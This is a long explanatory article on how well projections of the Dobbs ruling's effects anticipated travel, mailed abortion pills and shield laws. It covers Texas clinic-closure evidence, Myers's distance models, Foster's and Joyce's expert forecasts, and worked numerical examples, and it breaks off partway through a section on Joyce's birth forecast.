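# How accurately forecasts of the Dobbs decision's effects anticipated travel, mailed pills and shield laws

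## What the Dobbs decision changed and how a forecast of its effects can be judged

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, decided on June 24, 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion that it had recognized in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. States could then ban abortion, and about a quarter of them were enforcing bans by the end of the year. The national number of abortions rose, according to *Abortion Trends Before and After Dobbs* (2026), a review by the health policy research group KFF, although most observers had expected it to fall. Births in the states with bans were higher than they would otherwise have been. Researchers had published projections before the ruling, and several separate datasets now show what people did, so the episode can test how well anyone can predict the effect of a restrictive rule when people look for ways around it. The same question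 comes up for rules restricting AI.

### The ruling and the thirteen states

*Roe* and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the 1992 decision that upheld *Roe*'s core, kept states from banning abortion before viability, the stage at which a fetus can survive outside the womb. Mississippi passed a ban at 15 weeks, well before viability. After lower courts blocked it, the state asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule both decisions. The majority did so and returned the regulation of abortion to "the people and their elected representatives."

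A trigger ban is an abortion ban written to take effect only if *Roe* was overturned. Shortly before the ruling, Nash and Guarnieri counted thirteen states with such bans in *13 States Have Abortion Trigger Bans*. Both work at the Guttmacher Institute, a research and advocacy organization that supports abortion rights and has counted US abortions for decades. The bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota would start at once, and those in Idaho, Tennessee and Texas after 30 days. Arkansas, Mississippi, Missouri, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming first needed an official step, usually certification by the attorney general or governor that *Roe* had been overturned.

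Thirteen states were also enforcing near-total bans at the end of 2022, but they were not the same thirteen that had trigger bans. *The Road Not Taken* (Myers, Dench and Pineda-Torres, 2025), a study of the bans' effect on births, lists nine enforcing states in the South (Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama, Tennessee, Kentucky and West Virginia) and four elsewhere (Missouri, Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho). Courts had held up the trigger bans in North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming. Alabama, West Virginia and Wisconsin had no trigger ban but were enforcing other bans. West Virginia's legislators, for instance, passed a new ban after the ruling, as the Los Angeles Times' *Undoing of Roe quickly shifts abortion in states* (2022) reported. All thirteen enforced bans allow an abortion to save the patient's life, but only three make an exception for rape or incest.

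The term *ban state* means a state enforcing a near-total ban of this kind. It excludes Georgia, which bans abortion at around six weeks. People are unlikely to discover a pregnancy before about four weeks, so a six-week limit leaves them at most about two weeks to decide, find the money and get an appointment. This limit is severe enough that some researchers reasonably pool six-week states with ban states, but the pooled figures don't isolate the effects of near-total bans.

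Wisconsin is harder to classify than the other states on the list. Its ban was a disputed law from 1849, and the state's attorney general said he would not enforce it. Clinics stopped providing abortions anyway, and Connecticut Public (2022), which kept a running guide to state laws, recorded that care was largely unavailable for 15 months, until September 2023. Wisconsin was therefore a ban state in practice during that period.

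### How pills came to travel by mail

A medication abortion uses two drugs. Mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that a pregnancy needs to continue. The patient takes misoprostol a day or two later to make the uterus contract and expel the pregnancy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved mifepristone in September 2000 but allowed providers to dispense it only in person, so for twenty years most patients still had to travel to a clinic.

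The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Mifepristone for Medical Termination of Pregnancy* describes how that rule was lifted in stages. On July 13, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a federal court barred the agency from enforcing it. The order lapsed in January 2021, and in April the agency announced that it would again not enforce the rule during the public health emergency. On December 16, 2021, it announced that it would drop the requirement permanently, though the formal paperwork took until January 2023. The agency says the change resulted from an older lawsuit and was not a response to *Dobbs*. This sequence matters a good deal for judging forecasts, because anyone making a projection in the spring of 2022 could know that pills might lawfully travel by mail in much of the country but had very little data on how many people would get them that way.

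A telehealth abortion is a medication abortion in which a licensed US clinician prescribes pills remotely and sends them by mail. Myers and colleagues counted 26 states, plus the District of Columbia, that permitted it. The other 24, including the states that went on to ban abortion, effectively prohibited it, for instance by requiring a physician to be physically present. People in those 24 states could still manage an abortion themselves, without a licensed US clinician. Some got pills from volunteer networks or overseas websites. Others used Aid Access, whose European doctors wrote prescriptions that a pharmacy in India filled, with a wait of two to four weeks.

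Shield laws protect a state's own clinicians from other states' penalties, and the relevant ones here cover mailing abortion pills to patients in states that restrict abortion. Massachusetts passed the first such law in July 2022, a month after *Dobbs*, according to States Newsroom. Clinicians began using these laws to reach patients in states with bans nearly a year later. Aid Access started serving those patients through US clinicians in mid-June 2023, as soon as New York's governor signed that state's version, according to Ms. Magazine's *U.S. Clinicians Can Now Mail Abortion Pills to States Banning Abortion* (2023).

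The switch changed which abortions the statistics include. A Texan who ordered pills from Aid Access in May 2023 had a self-managed abortion, which counts of abortions provided by US clinicians would leave out. The same order in July could be counted as a telehealth abortion. Some of the later rise in recorded abortions therefore reflects the change of supplier, and only the rest reflects an increase in the number of people who ended a pregnancy.

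The law on all of this is still unsettled. The FDA is reviewing mifepristone's safety again and expects to report by March 2027, according to ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026). The Supreme Court has blocked changes to the drug's availability until it takes up the case again.

### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Whether the bans "reduced abortion" depends on the measure. It could be the number of abortions nationwide, the number performed in ban states, or the number that residents of ban states obtained anywhere (*resident abortions*). It could also be the number of births, which rises when people carry to term pregnancies they would otherwise have ended.

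An invented country with two states, A and B, shows how much these can differ. Before any ban, A's residents obtain 100 abortions a year, 90 in A and 10 in B, and B's residents obtain 500, all in B. Then A bans abortion and its clinics close. Fifty of A's residents now travel to B, and twenty receive pills by mail from a clinician there, so resident abortions for A total 70. Ten more people buy pills from an overseas seller, and twenty give birth. In the same year, abortion becomes cheaper and quicker to get in B, and B's residents obtain 560.

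| | Year before the ban | Year after, with the ban | Year after, had A not banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortions in the whole country | 600 | 630 | 660 |
| Abortions in person inside A | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Abortions obtained by A's residents | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Births to A's residents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 980 |

The national number rises by 5% while A's residents obtain 30% fewer abortions, because B is much larger and a modest rise there outweighs a steep fall in A. Myers and colleagues report the same pattern in the real figures, with an 11% national rise between 2020 and 2023 and a 32% fall among residents of ban states. The national rise therefore does not show that bans prevent no abortions, and the zero in the second row does not mean that all of those abortions were prevented.

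No single data source covers all four rows. The Society of Family Planning's #WeCount has counted abortions provided by licensed US clinicians each month since April 2022. It records the state where each abortion took place, but not where the patient lives. Guttmacher's figures assign patients to their home states but omit pills mailed into states that restrict telehealth, so Myers and colleagues warn that their 32% may overstate the fall. Neither source would include the ten people in the example who ordered from overseas. Birth certificates capture nearly every birth, but they arrive months later and don't show whether the mother had wanted an abortion.

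### Compared with what?

The last column of the table shows the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the ban, and it changes how two rows should be read. The national number rose by 30 because numbers in B were already climbing, but it was still 30 lower than it would have been without the ban in A. Births in A stayed at 1,000 from one year to the next, but without the ban they would have fallen to 980.

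No one can observe what would have happened without *Dobbs*, so researchers have to estimate it. Birth rates, for example, had been falling for years before the decision and probably kept falling in most states into 2023, according to the Guttmacher Institute's 2024 review of early research by Rachel Jones and Lisa Remez. A simple before-and-after comparison could therefore easily have found no effect. The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in places without the law from the change in places with it and treats the remainder as the law's effect. The first such study of births after *Dobbs* compared the thirteen ban states with the District of Columbia and 24 states that had added no restrictions.

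The method assumes that both groups would have moved in parallel without the bans, and that the bans left the comparison group alone. The second assumption is shaky because *Dobbs* also prompted a response in states where abortion stayed legal. Donations to abortion funds, which help patients with fees and travel, rose by 88%, and virtual clinics multiplied. If easier access lowered births in those states, the subtraction makes the bans' effect on births look somewhat larger than it was.

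The measured change also depends on the baseline. Guttmacher compares with 2020, the last full year before *Dobbs* for which it has reliable national figures. Most telehealth abortion came later, so a rise since 2020 includes growth that the FDA's decision would have caused without *Dobbs*. #WeCount's baseline is April and May 2022. By then Texas had been enforcing a six-week ban for more than half a year, so a comparison with those months misses any earlier fall in abortions there. Oklahoma also banned abortion outright during the baseline period, on May 25, a month before the ruling.

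### Holding a forecast to its conditions

Forecasts made before June 2022 had two parts, one about law and one about behavior. The best-known legal forecast was the Guttmacher Institute's *26 States Are Certain or Likely to Ban Abortion Without Roe* (2021). Only thirteen states were enforcing near-total bans at the end of 2022, but the size of the miss depends on whether one counts bans being enforced or bans on the books. Temple University's Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) found near-total bans on the books in 19 states on January 1, 2023, with nine of them facing legal challenges. An update to *Six Months Post-Roe, 24 US States Have Banned Abortion or Are Likely* (Nash and Guarnieri, 2023) reported that Indiana, whose ban a court had put on hold, and North Dakota both had total bans by September 2023.

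If a forecast assumed that 26 states would ban abortion and thirteen did, a smaller fall in abortions than predicted would not show whether the forecaster understood how people would behave. A fair test is to rerun the forecaster's method with the thirteen actual bans and compare the result with what happened. Adding up the published figures for those thirteen states is not always enough, because many projections use a distance model, which predicts how far abortions fall as the drive to the nearest clinic lengthens. The drive for someone in Kentucky depends on whether Indiana and Ohio have also banned abortion, so taking one state off the list changes the prediction for its neighbors.

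A forecast of the bans' effects can fairly take the list of ban states as given, because courts and legislatures settle that list and the forecaster is asking what happens next. Donations, new clinics and shield laws are part of what happened next, so the forecast should be judged on whether it anticipated them. Myers and colleagues observe that the earlier projections "rely on pre-Dobbs behaviors." One could defend such a projection as a statement of what would happen if people kept acting as they had. That is a respectable modeling exercise, but a forecast defended this way cannot be proved wrong, because it assumes the behavior it was supposed to predict.

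### Three degrees of anticipation

A workaround is any way, lawful or not, to get an abortion that legislators intended a ban to prevent. Travel and mailed pills are the main ones. Forecasters can anticipate a workaround to very different degrees, as state A illustrates.

An analyst might work out, before the ban, that 50 of A's 100 patients will travel to B. She may *name* mailed pills, noting that some of the others will probably order them, but still publish a headline fall of 50. She may *put a number on it*, estimating that between 20 and 40 people will order pills, but leave the headline at 50. Or she may *build it into the forecast*: 20 people get pills from a clinician in B and 10 from overseas, so resident abortions fall by 30 and births rise by 20. Without the pills, her method would have forecast 50 extra births, two and a half times as many. A forecast has reached this last degree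 if changing the assumed size of the workaround changes the headline figure.

Naming a workaround in a forecast is easy, since a long enough list will contain the one that people end up using. Including one in the estimate can make the estimate less accurate, because an analyst who assumes that every remaining patient will get pills does worse than one who leaves pills out. How far a forecast anticipated workarounds and how accurate its number was therefore need to be judged separately.

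A forecast should also be judged by what the analyst could have known at the time. There was long-standing evidence on travel. New York legalized abortion three years before *Roe*, thousands of women went there from nearby states, and economists later found that *Roe* changed births less in the states close to New York. There was a shorter record for overseas pills, which were already on sale. There was no record for shield laws covering mailed pills, because no state passed one until the month after the ruling.

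## Statistical projections based on distance to a clinic

The best-known numerical forecasts of the effects of losing *Roe* came from distance models. An analyst with a list of states likely to ban abortion and a map of clinics can fairly easily calculate how much farther people will have to drive, but estimating how many will make the drive is much harder. Most of the evidence on that came from Texas, where a 2013 law shut nearly half of the clinics within a few months.

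### What happened when Texas clinics closed

Texas House Bill 2 (HB2) required doctors who performed abortions to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles. Many hospitals give these privileges only to doctors who admit a minimum number of patients, and most abortion providers could not reach the minimum because their patients so rarely need a hospital. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Cunningham, Lindo and colleagues, 2017) reports that 18 of the state's 42 clinics closed between the law's enactment in July 2013 and the start of enforcement on November 1. The average distance to a clinic rose from 21 miles to 44, and the share of women living more than 100 miles away from 5% to 15%. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2016, but many of the clinics never reopened.

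The Texas clinic closures were close to an experiment because they were sudden, unrelated to local demand and uneven across counties. Houston kept a clinic, while in parts of west Texas the drive grew by more than 100 miles. Cunningham and colleagues compared counties using difference-in-differences, after checking that abortion rates in the counties that later lost access had followed the same trend as the rest from 2009 to 2012. Relative to having a clinic within 50 miles, they estimated that abortion rates were 16% lower at 50 to 100 miles, 30% lower at 100 to 150 and 45% lower at 150 to 200. They found no further fall beyond 200 miles. The same team's journal version, *How Far Is Too Far?* by Lindo, Myers and colleagues (2019), also reports the 16% reduction at 50 to 100 miles.

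The effect of distance is easier to see in McAllen, in far south Texas, than in the regression. McAllen's clinic closed on November 1, 2013, leaving the nearest one about 150 miles away in Corpus Christi. The local abortion rate fell by 64% between 2012 and 2014. After a court exemption let the clinic reopen in September 2014, the rate returned to nearly its earlier level.

Closures also made the remaining clinics more crowded. In 2015, the wait for an appointment in Dallas rose from 2 days to 20 after a large clinic closed, even though others in the city stayed open. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each additional 100,000 women of childbearing age per clinic cut the abortion rate by a further 7%. The later national forecasts included the effect of distance but not of crowding.

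Quast, Gonzalez and colleagues (2017), in *Abortion Facility Closings and Abortion Rates in Texas*, found that an additional 100 miles was associated with a 10% lower abortion rate, less than half the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. They also found that distances of 200 miles or more accounted for most of the relationship, while Cunningham and colleagues found no additional effect in that range. This disagreement matters for forecasting because statewide bans leave many people more than 200 miles from a clinic.

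### Abortions that fell further than births rose

Fischer, Royer and White (2018), in *The Impacts of Reduced Access to Abortion and Family Planning Services*, asked whether Texas births rose by as much as abortions fell. In counties left without a clinic within 50 miles, recorded abortions dropped by 16.7%. Texas had about 17 abortions for every 100 births, so if each missing abortion had become a birth, births would have risen by about 2.9% (0.167 × 0.173). They rose by 1.3%, so 55% of the expected extra births did not occur.

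Some women must have ended pregnancies in ways that Texas did not record, or avoided becoming pregnant. Unrecorded abortions are the more likely explanation, because sales of condoms and emergency contraceptives barely changed. Pharmacies in Mexico sell misoprostol without a prescription, and recorded abortions fell most sharply in the counties along the Mexican border. Texas also had incomplete records of trips to other states. For example, New Mexico stopped recording in 2013 where its out-of-state patients came from. The recorded trips were few but increasing. According to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, Texans obtained 66,098 abortions in 2012, 97 of them out of state, and 53,882 in 2014, 754 of them out of state.

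Four years before *Dobbs*, there was already a published estimate of how much people got around a loss of clinics, but it was shaky because it depended on the starting year of the birth data. Fischer and colleagues preferred to start in 2012, because birth trends in the two groups of counties had diverged before then. With data from 2006 onward, the same measure shows a 2.8% rise, and the gap almost disappears.

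### The 2019 forecast and its 2020 update

Caitlin Myers, an economist at Middlebury College, worked on the Texas study and then on most of the national forecasts. Abortion rights groups have paid her as an expert witness. The first forecast was Myers, Jones and Upadhyay (2019), *Predicted changes in abortion access and incidence in a post-Roe world*. They used a national database of abortion facilities to measure the drive from each county's center of population to the nearest facility. They then removed from the data the facilities in states that might ban abortion, measured every drive again, and applied the Texas estimates to the difference.

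The projections covered two scenarios. In the first, only the eight states that then had trigger bans prohibited abortion. In the second, thirteen more states at high risk of banning it also did so, for a total of 21. Under the second scenario, 39% of American women aged 15 to 44 would have to drive farther to a clinic. The increases would range from less than a mile to 791 miles and average 249 miles in the affected regions. If women there responded to the added distance as Texans had, the abortion rate in those regions would fall by 32.8% in the first year (95% confidence interval 25.9% to 39.6%), and between 93,546 and 143,561 women would not reach a clinic.

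Dividing each end of that range by the corresponding end of the percentage interval gives about 361,000 abortions a year, so the range in the number of women is the percentage interval multiplied by that total. It reflects the statistical uncertainty in the Texas estimates, but not the possibility that Alabama or Ohio would respond differently from Texas, or that a ban would set off reactions that a licensing rule had not.

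The projected 32.8% fall applies only to places where the drive to a clinic would get longer, including some in states without bans. In Minnesota, for instance, the average distance would have risen from 37 miles to 46, because some residents' nearest clinic was across a state line. The Guttmacher Institute's press release on the study, *Residents of the Midwest and the South Would Be Most Affected*, described the figure as a 33% fall in "the overall abortion rate", which a reader could take for a national figure.

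The 2019 analysis implied that abortions would fall nationally by at least 13%. In October 2020, with the Senate about to confirm Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court, Myers updated the analysis for the New York Times article *What Happens if Roe v. Wade Is Overturned?* She now assumed bans in 22 states, ten of which had trigger laws. The nearest clinic would close for 41% of women of childbearing age, and their average distance to a clinic would rise from 36 miles to 280. Legal abortions would fall by at least 14%, or about 100,000 a year. People who say that forecasters expected abortions to drop by a seventh usually mean this estimate.

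On the Texas curve behind these numbers, an extra 100 miles cut abortions by about 30% where the nearest clinic had been five miles away, but a longer drive changed little where the nearest clinic was already 250 miles away. The forecast therefore showed almost no effect from a ban in some of the places with the worst access, such as parts of Missouri and Mississippi, because people there had very little access left to lose.

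State politics had changed between the two versions. In 2020, for example, Wisconsin looked less likely to ban abortion than it had in 2019, but its clinics stopped providing abortions after *Dobbs*.

### Myers's county model

In *Measuring the Burden*, Myers (2021) set out to avoid the weakness of forecasting the whole country from Texas. She compiled a record of every abortion facility since 2009 that a patient could readily have found, and collected county-level counts of residents' abortions from more than thirty state health departments. Between 2009 and 2019, the drive to a clinic got longer in 568 counties and shorter in 355, so she could learn from openings as well as closures across the country.

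Her model is a Poisson regression, the standard tool for outcomes that are counts. In slightly simplified notation:

E[Y] = exp( f(d) + βX + county effect + year effect )

E[Y] is the expected number of abortions that a county's residents obtain in a year, per woman aged 15 to 44 living there. Myers fits the same equation to births in the following year, because pregnancies take time.

The part of the model that a forecaster needs is f(d), where d is the driving distance to the nearest clinic in hundreds of miles. In the preferred version, f(d) = −0.275d + 0.046d². The negative first coefficient means that abortions fall as the drive gets longer, and the positive second one means that each extra mile matters less than the one before.

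X is the set of factors that change over time and could affect abortion on their own, such as unemployment, poverty, the age and ethnic mix of the population, Medicaid rules and mandatory waiting periods. β gives their weights. The county effect accounts for permanent differences between counties, such as a large university or a very religious population. The year effect accounts for changes that happen everywhere at once, including the long national decline in abortion. With these controls, the estimate of f is again a difference-in-differences estimate, but it uses hundreds of changes in counties' driving distances instead of a single law.

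Finally, exp turns the sum into a product. A longer drive then removes a given percentage of abortions, whatever number the county started with.

Myers estimated that increasing the distance to a clinic from 0 to 100 miles reduces abortions by 20.5% and raises births by 2.4%. The next 100 miles reduce abortions by 12.7% and raise births by 1.6%. The 20.5% estimate is somewhat smaller than the single-state estimates she gives for Texas (25.8%) and Wisconsin (24.9%). The first 100 miles raised births more among Black women (3.3%) than among white women (2.1%), and most among teenagers aged 15 to 19 (5.0%).

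Myers tests whether next year's distance to a clinic predicts this year's abortions, which it should not do if distance causes the change. She reports no substantial sign that it does, but the coefficients on future distance in the abortion model are statistically significant. They are small compared with the effect of current distance and change sign from year to year, so they look more like noise than a trend that would undermine the result.

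### One county from 0 to 200 miles

Take an invented county with about 84,000 women aged 15 to 44. At the average rates in Myers's data, they have roughly 1,000 abortions and 5,200 births a year. Suppose that they start with a clinic next door, that clinics then close one after another, and that nothing else changes. Her coefficients give the following:

| Drive to the nearest clinic | Abortions | Fewer than at 0 miles | Births | More than at 0 miles |
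|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | 1,000 | | 5,200 | |
| 50 miles | 882 | 118 | 5,265 | 65 |
| 100 miles | 795 | 205 | 5,321 | 121 |
| 150 miles | 734 | 266 | 5,366 | 166 |
| 200 miles | 694 | 306 | 5,401 | 201 |

At 100 miles, d is 1 and f is −0.275 + 0.046 = −0.229. The exponential of −0.229 is 0.795, so 795 of the original 1,000 abortions still take place. At 200 miles, d is 2 and f is −0.550 + 0.184 = −0.366, so 694 still take place.

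The table also shows that the fall over the second hundred miles, given as 12.7% in the 2021 paper and 12.8% in the version published in 2023, is relative to the level at 100 miles. Myers computes each percentage by taking the exponential of the change in f and subtracting one. The second fall is therefore 12.8% of 795, or about 102 abortions, rather than the 128 that a reading in percentage points would give. The total fall over 200 miles is 31%, not the 33.3% obtained by adding 20.5 and 12.8.

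At 100 miles from a clinic, there are 205 fewer abortions but only 121 more births. The difference of 84 consists of miscarriages, abortions that no health department recorded, and pregnancies avoided because people took more care. Myers notes that births would not rise at all if every missing abortion were a self-managed abortion or an avoided pregnancy, and would rise by 3.9% if every one became a birth. Her estimate of 2.4% is about three fifths of the way between the two. A birth forecast from this model therefore reflects the effect of some self-managed abortion, at whatever level was typical in the 2010s.

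The curve is less reliable at long distances because most of its flattening comes from Texas. Without Texas, the coefficients become −0.239 and 0.011, and the second is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first hundred miles still reduce abortions by about 20%, but the next hundred reduce them by about 19%, compared with 13% in the full data. Forecasts for people far from any clinic therefore depend on Texas more than the use of national data would suggest.

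The quadratic also predicts that abortions fall only until about 299 miles, where they are 34% below their starting level, and then rise. Taken literally, it gives slightly more abortions at 400 miles than at 200. This hardly mattered for studying the closures of the 2010s, the largest of which added 307 miles, but it matters a good deal for bans. In October 2021 the Guttmacher Institute calculated that if 26 states banned abortion entirely, the average one-way drive would grow by 525 miles in Texas and 630 in Louisiana. Guttmacher did not predict how many abortions would be lost, and anyone who wanted that number had to decide how the curve behaves at distances where there were almost no data.

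### The forecast for 24 states

The 2021 paper only measured the effect of distance. The journal version, *Forecasts for a post-Roe America* (Myers 2023), added the forecast. It also extended the data by a year, to 2020, which barely changed the estimates. As the distance to a clinic increases from 0 to 100 miles, abortions fall by 19.4% and births rise by 2.2%. Over the next 100 miles, abortions fall by 12.8% and births rise by 1.6%. Myers predicted that if 24 states banned abortion, about a quarter of their residents seeking one would be "trapped by distance" and not reach a clinic. About three quarters of those trapped, or about 19 of every 100 people seeking an abortion, would give birth.

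The three-quarters share is higher than the three fifths for the county in the worked example, likely in part because abortion was less common, relative to births, in much of the South and Midwest than in the average county. The same percentage rise in births therefore accounts for a larger share of the missing abortions there.

The paper appeared in September 2023, more than a year after *Dobbs*, so it can't count as a forecast of the law, and its 24-state scenario did not match the bans then in force. It is still a useful test of the distance model because its data end in 2020, before anyone's behavior could reflect the bans.

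A third, a seventh and a quarter look like three conflicting predictions. Mostly they are fractions of different things.

| Forecast | States assumed to ban | Predicted fall in abortions | Among whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers, Jones and Upadhyay | 21 | 32.8% | Everyone whose drive gets longer |
| The New York Times | 22 | At least 14% | The whole country |
| Myers, 2023 | 24 | About 25% | Residents of the 24 states |

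Some of the drop from a third to a quarter is probably due to the change of method, since the national curve is less steep than the Texas one over the first 100 miles.

Distance is the only part of these projections that can be checked against later data without a theory of behavior. The 2019 study projected that the average American woman's distance from a clinic would rise from 25 miles to 122 if 21 states banned abortion. By April 2023 the average was 86 miles, according to LAist's *How many miles do you have to travel to get abortion care?* Fewer than 21 states were enforcing bans, and some new clinics had opened near the borders of states with bans. The 2020 update projected that 41% of women would lose their nearest clinic and live 280 miles from the next. *Access to Abortion Care and Low-Income Women's Health* (Hofmann, Myers and colleagues, 2024) found that 22% of women lived farther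 from a clinic than before, at an average distance of 317 miles. The bans increased the distance for about half as many women as in the 2020 scenario, but left those women somewhat farther from a clinic. Myers's later work on actual births, with other colleagues, also found the largest effects where driving distance had increased most.

### What the forecasters said they had left out

All of these forecasts include one workaround, travel, because a distance model estimates how many people will travel. In the county used as the worked example, the model predicts that 694 of 1,000 women will drive 200 miles, and that main result changes if the assumed willingness to drive changes. Travel therefore gets the highest of the three degrees of anticipation in every forecast, although the modelers assumed the willingness to travel of the 2010s, before anyone had donated in response to *Dobbs*.

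New clinics near the borders of ban states were easy to foresee, and forecasters mentioned them. The New York Times listed them among the reasons nobody could predict the number precisely. Rachel Jones, quoted in the Guttmacher Institute's release on the 2019 study, doubted that they would help many people in the South, who would have to cross several states to reach one. Forecasters could easily have added a hypothetical clinic in Carbondale, Illinois, or another border town and run the model again, but the published headline figures used the existing map of clinics.

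Self-managed abortion also gets the lowest of the three grades. Myers, Jones and Upadhyay wrote that longer distances could lead to more of it, and Guttmacher said in its release that the analysis could not predict how much. The 2020 article mentioned that some people might order pills by mail or have illegal surgical abortions. None of these caveats was quantified or changed the headline projection. Myers went a little further in 2021 with her bounds on births, which show how much self-managed abortion could change the birth figure at one extreme, but she did not estimate how common it would become.

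The 2020 headline's "at least 14%" is odd wording, because it suggests that the fall could only be larger than forecast. Crowded clinics would have made the fall larger, but border clinics and mailed pills, the article's main stated uncertainties, would have made it smaller. The wording is partly defensible because the forecast concerned only *legal* abortions, which would not have included those using pills from an overseas seller. But abortions using pills from a licensed US clinician would have counted, as would those at a new clinic in Illinois.

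Yet a distance model can account for mailed pills, as one study showed before *Dobbs*. In *Association of Travel Distance to Nearest Abortion Facility With Rates of Abortion*, Thompson, Sturrock and colleagues (2021) fitted a model to 2015 data from 27 states, then simulated telehealth abortion by setting every drive in the country to less than five miles. They used a short drive instead of zero because patients would still need some time to find and get the service. In the simulation, national abortions rose by 10.2%, from about 696,000 to 767,000. The increase was 20% in Texas, 36% in Mississippi and only 2% in California, where most people already lived near a clinic.

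Their evidence is weaker than Myers's because they compared different counties in a single year instead of following the same counties as clinics opened and closed. Urban and rural counties differ in many ways besides driving distance to a clinic. But they had quantified the workaround a year before the ruling, which is the second degree of anticipation.

Adding mailed pills to the distance calculation would have taken little extra work. Suppose that half the women in the example county could get pills by mail as easily as if the clinic were still next door, while the rest faced a drive of 200 miles. Abortions would then fall by 15% instead of 31%. The result depends heavily on the share of women assumed to have access by mail. To defend any particular share in 2021, a forecaster would have had to say who would mail pills into Texas and Mississippi once those states had banned abortion. At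 the time, no state had a law to protect clinicians who did so.

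## Expert judgment and the early signs that people would adapt

Texans were ordering abortion pills by mail well before any state protected the clinicians who might send them. Texas banned abortion at about six weeks in September 2021, so forecasters had nine months before *Dobbs* to see how people in a large state responded. A distance model has no obvious way to include this evidence, but experts can consider anything, including pill orders, fundraising and lawyers' plans. Several did, and most of them still expected a large fall in abortions.

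### Texas and the rest of the world before June 2022

Texas clinics provided 4,313 abortions in September 2020 and 2,164 in September 2021, the first month of the state's six-week ban. Kari White of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues collected these figures, which appear in *The effects of overturning Roe v. Wade in seven simple charts* (2022), a Nature article that the blog russiandemographix reposted. The number of Texans who went to other states for an abortion rose more than tenfold. Some clinics in neighboring states soon had waits of about three weeks, and others stopped making appointments.

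Pill orders responded even faster. Orders from Texas residents rose by 1,200% in the week the ban took effect, according to a May 2022 article on the religion site Patheos. Neither multiple is much use to a forecaster without the number it started from, because thirteen times a small number can still be small. A forecaster needed to know how many of the roughly 2,150 abortions missing from Texas clinics that month took place some other way. Some of the orders in that first week may also have come from people who weren't pregnant and wanted pills in reserve.

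Texas was an imperfect preview in other ways too. Half the usual number of abortions still took place there, and many Texans who missed the six-week limit could drive to Oklahoma, but Oklahoma had banned abortion by the time of the ruling. There was good evidence that people would adapt within weeks, but not of how many would manage to once clinics had closed across a whole block of states.

An international study by Jonathan Bearak of the Guttmacher Institute, Bela Ganatra of the World Health Organization and their colleagues offered evidence on long-run effects. It combined 2,415 data points, including surveys and health records, to estimate unwanted pregnancies and abortions in 195 countries and territories. Middle-income countries had similar rates of unintended pregnancy whatever their abortion laws, and legal restriction seemed to cut the abortion rate by only about 25%. Ganatra's explanation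 was that restrictions do not change whether people want a child, and that people "will try to do what they've decided to do."

A forecaster could have taken this as a rough guide to the ban states and expected three quarters of abortions to continue by one route or another. They might even have expected a smaller fall, since people in the ban states could drive to a place like Illinois, which few people in middle-income countries can do. But the study compared different countries rather than following each one as its laws changed, so the 25% may partly reflect other differences between them. It also covers illegal abortions, which are hard to count anywhere. Bearak did not want to extrapolate to the United States, telling Nature, "I don't think there's any comparable evidence."

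### Foster's one in four

Diana Greene Foster, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, made the best-known forecast based on judgment. She led the Turnaway Study, which followed almost a thousand women for up to five years and compared those who had just missed a clinic's time limit for an abortion with those who had just met it. Because the study covered what happens to people after a clinic turns them away, it couldn't show how many people a ban would stop from getting an abortion, and Foster had to use other evidence for that number.

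Foster (2022) published her predictions in Politico on June 8, sixteen days before the ruling. She wrote that in states that ban abortion, "approximately a quarter of women who otherwise would get ..." a sentence the anti-abortion group Live Action quoted in a hostile review, *Turnaway Study author gives '6 predictions' if Roe ends*. The forecast covers women in those states who wanted an abortion, not American women in general. It is easy to misread, partly because Foster's slides for a November 2023 talk, *Consequences of the End of Roe*, give the fraction without mentioning any states.

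The slides give two grounds for the number. Many studies had found that when Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, stopped paying for abortions in a state, about a quarter of the women who would otherwise have had one carried the pregnancy to term. Myers's work on driving distance had separately suggested that about a quarter of people might be unable to reach a clinic. These findings agree less than they seem to, because the Medicaid studies counted births, whereas Myers counted people who did not reach a clinic and expected only about three quarters of them to give birth. Both findings also predate widespread telehealth abortion, and neither involved a law that made abortion illegal.

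In *What's next in a post-Roe world* (2022), a May 16 episode of Crooked Media's legal podcast *Strict Scrutiny*, Foster predicted that wealthier people would travel and that people with computers, credit cards and the right knowledge would order pills online. She said minors, people with disabilities and people on low incomes would probably carry their pregnancies to term. She did not expect charity to close the gap. Abortion funds had helped many Texans get appointments before the six-week limit, but she thought it was "just not possible to scale" that effort to half of the states.

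This reasoning is unusually useful because it shows where the forecast could fail. Abortion funds provided more than $36 million in 2023, according to NBC News in *Why abortions rose after Roe was overturned*. But the funds never faced the test Foster had described, because about half as many states were enforcing near-total bans at the end of 2022 as she had assumed.

After the November 2024 election, Foster told NBC News that the world after *Dobbs* "wasn't as bad as we expected." She now thought the share of women in ban states who gave birth because they could not get an abortion might be in the low single digits.

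That revision probably goes too far. In the Texas data that Fischer and colleagues used, there were about 17 abortions for every 100 births. At that ratio, if a quarter of the women seeking an abortion gave birth instead, births would rise by a little over 4%. If 3% did, births would rise by only 0.5%. Births in ban states rose by about 2% on average, according to a study that NBC News cited in the same article. That implies that about 12% of the women seeking an abortion gave birth instead. The ratio varies between states and over time, but not enough to reduce 12% to the low single digits. By this rough estimate, Foster's first figure was about twice too high, and her second was too low by a larger factor. Myers has stayed close to her original figure, telling the advocacy group Roosevelt Forward that roughly one in four of those seeking an abortion in ban states no longer get one.

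### Joyce's forecast of births

Theodore Joyce of Baruch College made the most accurate forecast of births without fitting a model. He expected births in states with bans to rise "by between 1 and 2% in the first few years at most." His forecast appeared in *Health Economics Research and the Implications of Overturning Roe v. Wade* (2022), Angélica Meinhofer's interviews with seven economists for the newsletter of the American Society of Health Economists. Twelve states had banned most abortions by then, but there was no birth data yet.

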